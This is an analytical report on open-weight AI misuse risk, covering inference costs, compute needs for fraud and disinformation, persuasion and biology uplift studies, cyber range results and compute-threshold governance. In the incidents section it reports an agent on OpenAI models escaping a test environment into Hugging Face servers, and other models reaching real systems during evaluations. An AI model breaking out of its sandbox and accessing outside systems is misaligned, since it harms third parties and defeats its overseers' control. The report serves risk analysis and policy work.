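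Published weights don't guarantee a low price either. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at the same price per token as the closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Artificial Analysis' general tests, it also produced 150 million output tokens, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, and cost $2.11 per task.

The alternative is self-hosting, where users run the weights on machines they own or rent. CAISI self-hosted GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, using a version that stores each parameter in one byte (8 bits), so its 744 billion parameters take up about 744 gigabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page, and would need about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An ordinary personal computer has a small fraction of that memory.

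The cost per token of a self-hosted model depends on how heavily its machines are used, because they cost the same whether they are busy or idle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server rents for $30 an hour and can process 150 million tokens an hour when many users share it. Each million tokens then costs 20 cents. A single agent has to finish each step before starting the next, so it might process only 5 million tokens an hour. If that agent were the only user, a million tokens would cost $6, and a 100-million-token run would cost $600 instead of $20.

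API prices therefore tend to understate what one person would pay to run a large model privately. They can also overstate the cost of the computation, because they include the host's profit, or understate it if the host sells at a loss to attract customers.

The choice also affects oversight. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor its customers, although it may not. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks through its API. The lowest prices in AISI's comparison apply to users who let another company process every step of their work. Someone who wanted to avoid that would probably pay more.

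### How fast the cost is falling

The cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling steeply, but it is hard to give a single yearly rate. As an example with invented numbers, if reaching a certain test score cost 10 cents a question at first and 0.1 cents 18 months later, the cost would have fallen 100-fold, or about 22-fold a year.

Such rates depend heavily on the test, the score and the dates chosen. If only the most expensive model can reach a score at first, the cost of reaching it can fall steeply once small models can do so too. The average cost across many tests and scores falls more slowly. Annual rates also exaggerate sudden changes, because they extend the pace of a drop over a few months to a full year.

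Each row of AISI's cost figures compares an open-weight model with an older closed model that performed about as well, and converts the difference in cost to a yearly rate.

| Comparison | Time between releases | Fall in cost | Same fall as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to GLM-5.2, range run | About 7 months | 1.8-fold | About 3-fold |
| Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2, narrow tasks | 4 months | 2.5-fold | About 15-fold |
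| Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrow tasks | 5 months | 45-fold | About 9,000-fold |

The 9,000-fold yearly drop in the cost of cyber tasks is unlikely to recur, because it comes from comparing one developer's prices with those of another that charges far less, and such a switch can happen only once. Even for GLM-5.2, the yearly rate of decline is five times higher on narrow tasks than on the range. A trend from question-and-answer tests is therefore a poor guide to the cost of long cyber runs, which use far more tokens and depend on the price of re-reading text.

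Test runs also don't necessarily get cheaper as prices fall, because newer models can make use of larger budgets on harder tasks. An average GLM-5.2 run cost about $46 and stalled around a third of the way through "The Last Ones". Four months later, a Kimi K3.1 Pro run that cost about $42 could get all the way through a better-defended network, although most attempts failed.

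## Fraud, disinformation and biological misuse

Fraud and disinformation depend mostly on text, images and speech, which small models can produce, so compute limits them even less than it limits cyberattacks. Writing a million tokens of text with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is nearly 600 times less than a 100-million-token cyber range run with GLM-5, which takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the inference formula.

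### Puri's estimates

The most detailed public estimate comes from RAND's *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), which calculates how much computation an AI model would need to produce the same amount of material as historical cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion with fake images. Puri divided each campaign into text, image and audio generation, measured how much computation openly available models use for each, and added up the results. The calculations assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

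Because many details of the historical campaigns are uncertain, Puri used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen values for unknowns such as message length and model size. Puri then extended the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions, upward to allow for steps the simulation left out and downward to allow for more efficient software.

Nearly all the campaigns can run on consumer-grade hardware, although that term is slightly loose because one of the two chips Puri used for comparison was made for data centres. Disinformation and email fraud campaigns can spread their computation over weeks, so they need little computing power at any moment. A live voice scam uses little computation in total, but the model has to answer within seconds, so the speed of the hardware matters more than the total. Some upper estimates exceed what one chip can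 do, but most of the campaigns are easy to divide among several chips.

Hardware requirements are probably falling. Puri analyzed data on more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. Some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, so practical ability may have improved less than the scores.

### The comparison with lawful work

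Puri also concludes that limiting computation to stop such campaigns would disrupt ordinary business and research. The table gives Puri's estimates for five lawful uses in teraFLOP (TFLOP), or trillions of operations. The last column converts these estimates into tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, using the inference formula.

| Lawful use | Puri's estimate (TFLOP) | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|
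| Transcribing calls at a 20-seat call centre for 8 hours | 10–100 | 700–7,000 |
| Screening a 1,000-person organisation's email for 8 hours | 100–1,000 | 7,000–70,000 |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of automated driving | 10,000–100,000 | 0.7–7 million |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million | 7–70 million |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 1–10 million | 70–700 million |

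Puri says each of these uses takes more computation than any of the campaigns. That can't be right for the two smallest uses, because generating even 100,000 tokens of text with a 7-billion-parameter model would take more computation than either, and a large text campaign would need far more than that.

The email estimate also seems to contain an arithmetic error. The paper multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails each and 100 tokens per email, and gets 800,000 tokens. The correct product is 10 million, which would raise the estimate to about 10,000 TFLOP.

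A cap on total computation still can't separate fraudsters from laboratories or call centres, because harmful and lawful uses need overlapping amounts. A cap that stopped someone from generating a few million tokens with a small model would also stop a few hours of object recognition for a car.

Puri adds that one academic experiment takes enough computation to generate "hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content". For text, those pieces must be tokens, not finished posts or emails, because by the inference formula even the top of the protein estimate is only enough to generate about 70 million tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model, or 250 million with a 2-billion-parameter model.

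### Producing content is not the same as deceiving people

Puri measured the cost of producing as much material as a past campaign did. The results show that the computation required would not prevent someone from repeating such a campaign, but they don't show that the material would fool anyone or that the original campaigns worked because of their volume.

Puri concedes it is "not totally proven" that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns. The evidence is strongest for images and audio. In the studies Puri cites, people identified fakes from small models only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The evidence on fraudulent emails comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri extends this evidence to small open models because some rank higher than Claude 3.5 on a public leaderboard, but that leaderboard does not measure deception.

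The tenfold allowance for missing steps may also be too small for campaigns that use agents. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code. If an agent researched each target before writing to them, the research could use most of the compute. Such a campaign might need more compute than Puri's upper estimate, although the amount would still be small compared with training a model.

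Data on actual fraud can't settle the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no comprehensive statistics on how often fake content causes harm or how severe the harm is, partly because victims are often too embarrassed to report it. In one experiment it describes, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. This is good evidence that voice cloning can deceive people, but it doesn't show what share of victims would send money.

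### Model size and persuasion

Researchers have measured political persuasion much more thoroughly than fraud. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. They measured, on a 100-point scale, how far each conversation changed the person's agreement with a statement.

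Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points across all models, and 1.8 points across open models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way. Among models fine-tuned by their developers, persuasiveness had no reliable relationship with size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points, about as much as the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in training compute.

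Later studies also suggest that general capability is a poor predictor of persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven closed models on 19,145 people. On an immigration question, a conversation with a model raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructing the models to argue with facts and evidence made some more persuasive but made GPT-4.1 markedly less so.

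*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. But it had only three to five results per family, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

### Extra inference in a conversation

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested whether extra inference makes models more persuasive. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open models, about as much as the trend for similarly fine-tuned models would predict from 19 times the training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Models fine-tuned by their developers gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies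 were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Writing twelve replies with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter as much computation as writing one with a 405-billion-parameter model, the largest open model in the study. But the model that chose among the twelve replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how much people changed their minds. Someone without such data would have no reliable way to choose among the replies. The data would probably be harder to obtain than the extra inference compute.

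Longer replies can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found closed models more persuasive than every group of humans they tested, including champion debaters. When the researchers limited a model to replies as short and slow as the debaters', it lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the test doesn't show which mattered more.

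These conversations take very little compute. A model without the limits wrote 294 words per reply over about six and a half turns, or roughly 1,900 words in total. Even counting re-sent text, 100 million tokens would cover thousands of such conversations.

The nearest evidence on persuading people to give away money comes from a separate experiment in the same study. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with a model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised average donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. Giving pennies to a well-known charity is very different from sending savings to a stranger, so the result is weak evidence of success rates in fraud.

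There is almost no evidence on whether hidden reasoning, which can use far more tokens than the reply itself, makes a model more persuasive to people. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, but tested them on persuading other models, not people.

### Getting people into the conversation

Most of these studies paid people to have a political conversation, but a real campaign would need another way to start one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot that ran on a mix of the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and the closed Claude Sonnet 5. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

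Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that the first effect would shift a vote on the policy by 1 percentage point and the second by 21.

The treated group had 92,308 sessions with the chatbot, but basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of its members. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. More inference compute would not have given the chatbot more chances to raise the subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies.

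Their experiment tested a chatbot that people had chosen to use, not a network of fake accounts posting on social media. Such networks face a similar problem in reaching people, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, and that AI companies' investigations of influence operations found little evidence that people shared the content widely.

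Persuasion also fades. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models' average effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. For a lasting effect, a campaign would probably have to reach the same people repeatedly. That would multiply both the inference compute and the work of holding people's attention, which is harder than supplying the compute.

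### Inference budgets in biological misuse

Public assessments of biological misuse rarely vary the amount of inference compute. The clearest test is in OpenAI's pre-release study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on compute for further training. They trained gpt-oss to do as well as possible on biology tests, but it still scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on most of the company's own tests and was at best slightly ahead of other open-weight models.

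They also asked several copies of the model the same multiple-choice questions and took the most popular answer. Adding more copies did not improve the score.

Choosing a model's most common answer over many attempts can correct occasional slips, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. At least one of ten attempts would be right more than 99% of the time, but the user wouldn't know which. The most common answer in a thousand attempts would almost always be the wrong one.

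More attempts did help on the cyber tests in the same study, where the hidden string showed whether an attempt had succeeded. Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 attempts per task would raise the success rate on professional-level puzzles to 75%. When the model instead had to choose among its own proposed next steps, the gain was at most four percentage points.

The voting result applies to one method, one multiple-choice test and a model from August 2025. It doesn't rule out gains from longer reasoning or from an agent that works on a problem for hours.

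Controlled trials with people are the other main source of evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices for eight weeks in a physical laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested a modest benefit from AI, but was also consistent with no benefit.

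Hong and colleagues checked whether participants who used more tokens per session did better on one of the tasks. The association was not significant, and the data were consistent with odds of success from about 30% lower to 2.7 times higher. Participants chose how much to use the models, so those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

AI made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours per task, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer.

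Novices with AI improved over time on most of the tests, but they were also reading, checking and thinking, so the study doesn't show that more inference compute caused the improvement. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Those novices were probably limited more by their skill at using a model than by the number of tokens available.

Both trials used closed models from 2025. Open-weight models have generally been only months behind the best closed models, so the strongest open-weight models are probably now better than the ones in these trials. The results may therefore understate how much an open-weight model could help today.

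The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence of real-world help from AI mixed. It lists acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures as barriers for novices, but not inference compute. Legal and security concerns keep some results out of public view, so inference budgets could still matter despite the lack of published evidence on them.

### How the types of misuse compare

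| Type of misuse | Can the user check success cheaply? | Measured effect of extra inference | Other things needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Often, for example by gaining access | Longer runs and more attempts raise success rates in tests | Access to a target, and often a way to avoid detection |
| Fraud | Yes, but only after contacting a real person | Cheap to produce more material, but the effect on victims is largely unmeasured | A way to reach victims and receive money |
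| Disinformation | No, because changes in opinion are hard to observe | Better-chosen replies help in paid conversations | An audience and its attention |
| Biological misuse | Not with a computer alone | Voting did not help on one test, and there is little other evidence | Equipment, materials and practical skill |

Scale matters most for fraud, because each additional person contacted is another chance of success. A fraudster can make money even if almost everyone ignores the messages, whereas extra disinformation posts add little if nobody reads them.

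Misuse that requires little computation can still cause serious harm. Puri points out that someone using AI to help develop a dangerous pathogen might need very little computation, although the study did not estimate how much. Puri accepts that limiting computation would still reduce some other threats, such as mass surveillance, where harm grows with the amount of data an AI system can process.

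## What test costs leave out about real attacks

The price of solving a cyber test covers the model's tokens and little else. A real attacker must also find a way to reach the target, get past its defenders, and turn access into money or information. Tests that leave out these steps overstate the danger. Tests can also understate it, because a determined attacker may put more effort into one target than a testing agency puts into one task.

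| Left out of the test | Effect on estimated risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Overstates it | They can shut out an attacker who would have succeeded on an unwatched network |
| Warnings from failed attempts | Overstates it | The target may fix the weakness before the next attempt |
| Access | Overstates it | Testers often place the model where it can already reach the target |
| Human labour | Overstates it | People still choose targets, set up software and deal with stuck runs |
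| Turning access into gain | Overstates it | A criminal still has to sell the data or collect a payment |
| Tuning of the model and its software | Understates it | Testers often use a basic set-up that an attacker could improve |
| Larger token budgets | Understates it | Testers stop some runs that would have succeeded later |
| Human skill | Understates it | A person can take over the steps that the model can't do |
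| A choice of targets | Understates it | An attacker can move on to an easier network |

Human involvement adds to the cost of an attack, but people's skill also helps carry it out. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that tests of whether a model can finish a whole attack alone don't measure its progress on separate steps. A model that fails the full test may still speed up work that used to need a specialist, while a person directs the rest.

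Tests with small token budgets also understate how fast models are improving. The Decoder reports that, on AISI's fitted trend, models' time horizons on cyber tasks doubled every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, but every 40 to 50 days with 50 million.

A simple formula shows how the factors that testers leave out combine:

- Cost per profitable attack = cost of one attempt / (chance of technical success × chance that defenders don't stop it × chance of profiting from the access)

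Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt takes $50 of compute and $950 of labour, and that the three chances are 50%, 20% and 10%. Only one attempt in a hundred makes money, so each profitable attack costs $100,000. A test that counts only compute and the technical success rate would give a cost of $100 per success. A tenfold fall in token prices would cut the full cost by only 4.5%, whereas it would fall by more than 85% if the model did nine tenths of the labour at unchanged token prices. In this example, cheap inference lowers the cost of an attack mainly by replacing skilled work.

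### Zero Energy

In the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) earlier ranges, the designers planted a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no planted route. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that SpecterOps, a security firm, helped AISI build the range and that the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked the design.

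AISI ran three closed OpenAI models on the range with their cyber safeguards disabled.

| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The headlines quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI spent creating the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

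The costs suggest that the models' ability mattered more than how much AISI spent on each run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range for about 40% of what its predecessor cost. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 per hour to run, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

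GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of the three models that failed, and Thesis9 reports AISI's view that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. To separate the effects of ability and budget, AISI would have to test every model with the same series of increasing budgets and publish the success rate at each one.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to respond to alerts, so the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

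The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. That gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through, so the range could be harder or easier to attack than a real network. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

The results also don't reflect what the public can do with the Astra models, because OpenAI applies safeguards to the versions it sells. Safeguards make less difference to open-weight models because users can remove them. If an open-weight model reaches the same level of ability, a test with safeguards disabled will more closely reflect what its users can do.

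### When defenders respond

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes 22 short challenges covering detection evasion, network attacks and vulnerability research, and the model solved 20 of them at least once. One success in several tries is less useful on a monitored network, where a failed attempt may alert defenders. On multi-step attack scenarios, the model's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests with real software and hardware, its success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". Both are closed models from one company, so open-weight models may not follow the same pattern.

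In a real attack, the defender can respond. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already identified and contained the attack by the time OpenAI got in touch. But the agent had got in, and a technology company is probably better at spotting an AI agent than a typical business or hospital.

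The NCSC says the attack software that criminals currently run with AI models is noisy and therefore easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It warns that this may change if developers design later versions for stealth.

### Incidents up to December 2026

The clearest public cases of misuse involve closed models or commercial AI services. They include the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and the FortiGate attacks that AWS reported in 2026. In the espionage campaign, people did part of the work and supplied custom software, and a price per token would not include their labor or the software.

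The Hugging Face intrusion also involved closed models, but nobody was deliberately misusing them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the same summer, mostly using basic methods. These accidents are evidence of what models can do outside a simulated network, but not of how often criminals use them.

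The evidence about open-weight models is less specific. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. It said AI was reducing attackers' costs, largely because ready-made attack software is widely available and works with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC's statement gives no breakdown between the two, so it connects open-weight models with the overall rise but not with any particular attack.

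In other cases the model is unknown. Attackers compromised the European Commission in October, reportedly with one of these ready-made programs. Martin names the program but not the model it used. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the program.

October also brought a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, nicknamed "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, discusses it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). A disclosure often means that someone found a flaw in order to get it fixed, not that anyone used it in an attack. The wave shows that people are finding flaws faster, but not how many of those flaws criminals had already used.

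Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in late October. He considers the crypto industry a poor guide to new harm from AI because it has a long history of hacks.

### Why few attacks name an open-weight model

The shortage of public cases doesn't show that misuse of open-weight models is rare. A company that runs a closed model can keep records of accounts, prompts and outputs, and search them after an attack. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines leaves no such records with a provider. The victim may be able to tell from the speed and pattern of the activity that an agent was involved, but usually can't tell which model it used.

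Scientific American reported that OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face case and found that its own agent was responsible. If someone had run the agent on their own hardware with a downloaded model, no AI company would have had records to investigate.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with privately run open-weight models. If providers disclose 10% of the closed-model attacks, and investigators identify the model in 1% of the open-weight attacks, the public will hear of ten closed-model cases and one open-weight case.

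Companies that host open-weight models may keep logs too, so the gap in records is widest for models that people run privately. Because of this gap, a count of public cases can't show how common misuse is, though missing records aren't evidence that it is common. Estimates have to rely on other evidence, such as the total number of attacks or what investigators find on attackers' machines.

### Attackers, defenders and cheap inference

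A few weeks before his October essay, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since matched Mythos Preview's capability, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected existing trends to accelerate and bring more incidents, but he did not expect a sudden jump in risk.

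After the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this view, but he said he was nervous about it and that he is not a cyber expert. He now expects that the industry will have to change how it works with software, at considerable expense, and he doubted whether "fine" was the right word for that. He added that finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. Even with the Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built in Epoch AI's test, an attacker would still need to reach a victim.

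Lambert's point about the separate parts of an attack is strong, but his argument from the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release is weaker. Criminals need time to adopt new tools, and public evidence is least likely to capture the use of privately run models. Less than four weeks after his essay, the NCSC reported a marked rise in incidents. Lambert had predicted a rise, so the report doesn't refute him, but it shows that a quiet month is weak evidence.

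Defenders can use the same cheap inference as attackers, and Lambert describes open models as "providing balance". Software companies have their own source code, can test copies of their systems as often as they like without setting off alarms, and can fix a flaw for all their users in one update. Open-weight models also help defenders whom closed providers turn away. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users. Many small companies and volunteer projects may never apply for access.

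There are signs that this is working. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that major technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

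Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements can both be true if many attackers switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if incidents were reported late. It is hard to tell how much AI has added to the total without counts of all attacks, including those made without AI.

Irregular makes the opposing case, based on the volume of attacks. It argues that most organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity", meaning that skilled attackers are few and spend their time on valuable targets. A software company with 50 employees may be safe from expert attackers only because it isn't worth their time. If inference replaces some of that expertise, the company becomes worth attacking even though its defences haven't changed. Current tests don't measure this effect because they have a model attack one network at a time.

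More attacks can also overwhelm defences that work well against each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security team can investigate 100 alerts a day. If ordinary activity sets off 80 and attacks set off 10, the team can examine all 90. If attacks increase tenfold, there will be 180 alerts, and the team will have to leave 80 unexamined. The alerts that noisy attack software sets off therefore help only if someone has time to act on them.

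Irregular accepts that AI also improves defensive tools, but argues that attackers gain more because they can pick the weakest point, while defenders have to protect everything. Its evidence comes mainly from tests of models rather than counts of attacks, so the support is stronger for the claim that attacks are getting cheaper than for the claim that defenders will be overwhelmed. Irregular also thinks defenders can keep up if they use AI to apply proven measures consistently, such as limiting what an intruder can reach from a single foothold.

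The NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that autonomous defensive systems aren't mature enough to rely on. A hospital can't let a defensive agent shut down the wrong machine, while an attacker can tolerate an agent that breaks things on half its attempts.

The NCSC also says that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it has seen by following established good practice, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This favours defenders who keep their systems up to date. Faster fixing by software companies can temporarily make things worse for those who don't, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits for flaws that already had published fixes. A company that takes a month to install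 updates is exposed to every flaw fixed during that month, and software companies now fix far more of them.

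## How far inference compute can replace training compute

Running a model for longer or more times improves its results. This matters for rules based on training compute if the gains let the model match one trained with far more compute.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Someone who cares about a few important tasks could multiply the inference compute by 100,000 on those alone.

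If good performance requires a lot of inference, an open-weight model is less useful to anyone who wants to run it at scale, because each user has to pay for that inference. Ord therefore expects open-weight models to matter somewhat less overall. But he thinks some misuse risks could grow, because more models would be good enough for someone with only a few tasks.

Ord first made the case in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), under a heading about "breaking" governance by compute thresholds. By October, the heading used "complicate" instead. The later version adds that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with the most compute.

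Ord also describes a route in which a developer uses extra inference to produce training data for a better model. In that case the developer pays for the inference, and the improvement is built into the weights.

### Curves of equal capability

A graph can show the trade-off between training and inference compute, with training compute on one axis and inference compute per task on the other, both on logarithmic scales. A curve of equal capability joins all the combinations that give the same score. Moving along the curve means replacing some training compute with inference compute.

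The slope of the tradeoff curve shows how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute. The curve's span is the range over which this substitution works. Beyond that range, the curve bends into an L shape, and more inference compute no longer makes up for less training.

Forethought published Ord's rule of thumb for the slope. It counts each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training:

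- Effective training compute ≈ actual training compute × (inference multiplier)^0.7

With 10,000 times the inference, the multiplier term is about 630, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶. That is close to the 10²⁷ in Ord's example. But the formula doesn't limit how far inference can be scaled, so its estimate keeps rising as inference increases. Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau that extra compute can't overcome.

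In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones varied how much a program searched ahead before each move in the board game Hex. Each tenfold increase in training compute let the program play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

### Where the exchange rates come from

Most published rates for replacing training compute with inference compute in language models go back to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, July 2023). It gives different rates for different kinds of task.

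| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10 times | 10–100 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that divide into easier parts | About 100 times | 100–1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 1,000–10,000 times | 100,000–1 million times |

The last row is the most relevant to cyber misuse but has the weakest support. It is based mainly on AlphaCode, a 2022 system that generated many candidate programs for each coding problem. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated the trend over twice the range of the data and said they had low confidence in the result. On an easier mathematics test, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

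The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute also depends on the verifier. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its candidate programs, instead of having all of them checked, extra inference could reduce training compute by at most a factor of about 10, and that reduction required 28 times as much inference compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson could not measure the span for chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which is now one of the main ways to use extra inference compute. Their rates also start from models like the original GPT-4, which answered without long reasoning. Current models often reason at length by default, so their ordinary scores already include part of the gain.

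Later papers repeat these numbers, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) states that adding 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of inference compute usually replaces about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, and that in mathematics and coding, adding 5 to 6 replaces 3 to 4. Both figures come from the 2023 report, which Villalobos co-wrote. That report gave the first figure for tasks with sequential reasoning, not for language tasks in general.

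Pistillo and Villalobos add a newer example from a coding test, where 1,000 times the inference compute was worth slightly more than 100 times the training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference, but it cites Pistillo and Villalobos and offers no new measurement. Ord's figure of 0.7 is based on the 2023 report and the board-game study. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also takes its limit of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude per technique from the 2023 report.

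### A newer estimate from a science test

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis for MIRI uses more recent models. It compares their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the number of tokens each model generated. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

The ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The post gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The lower figure still falls within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks, and almost matches the factor of 15 in Hex.

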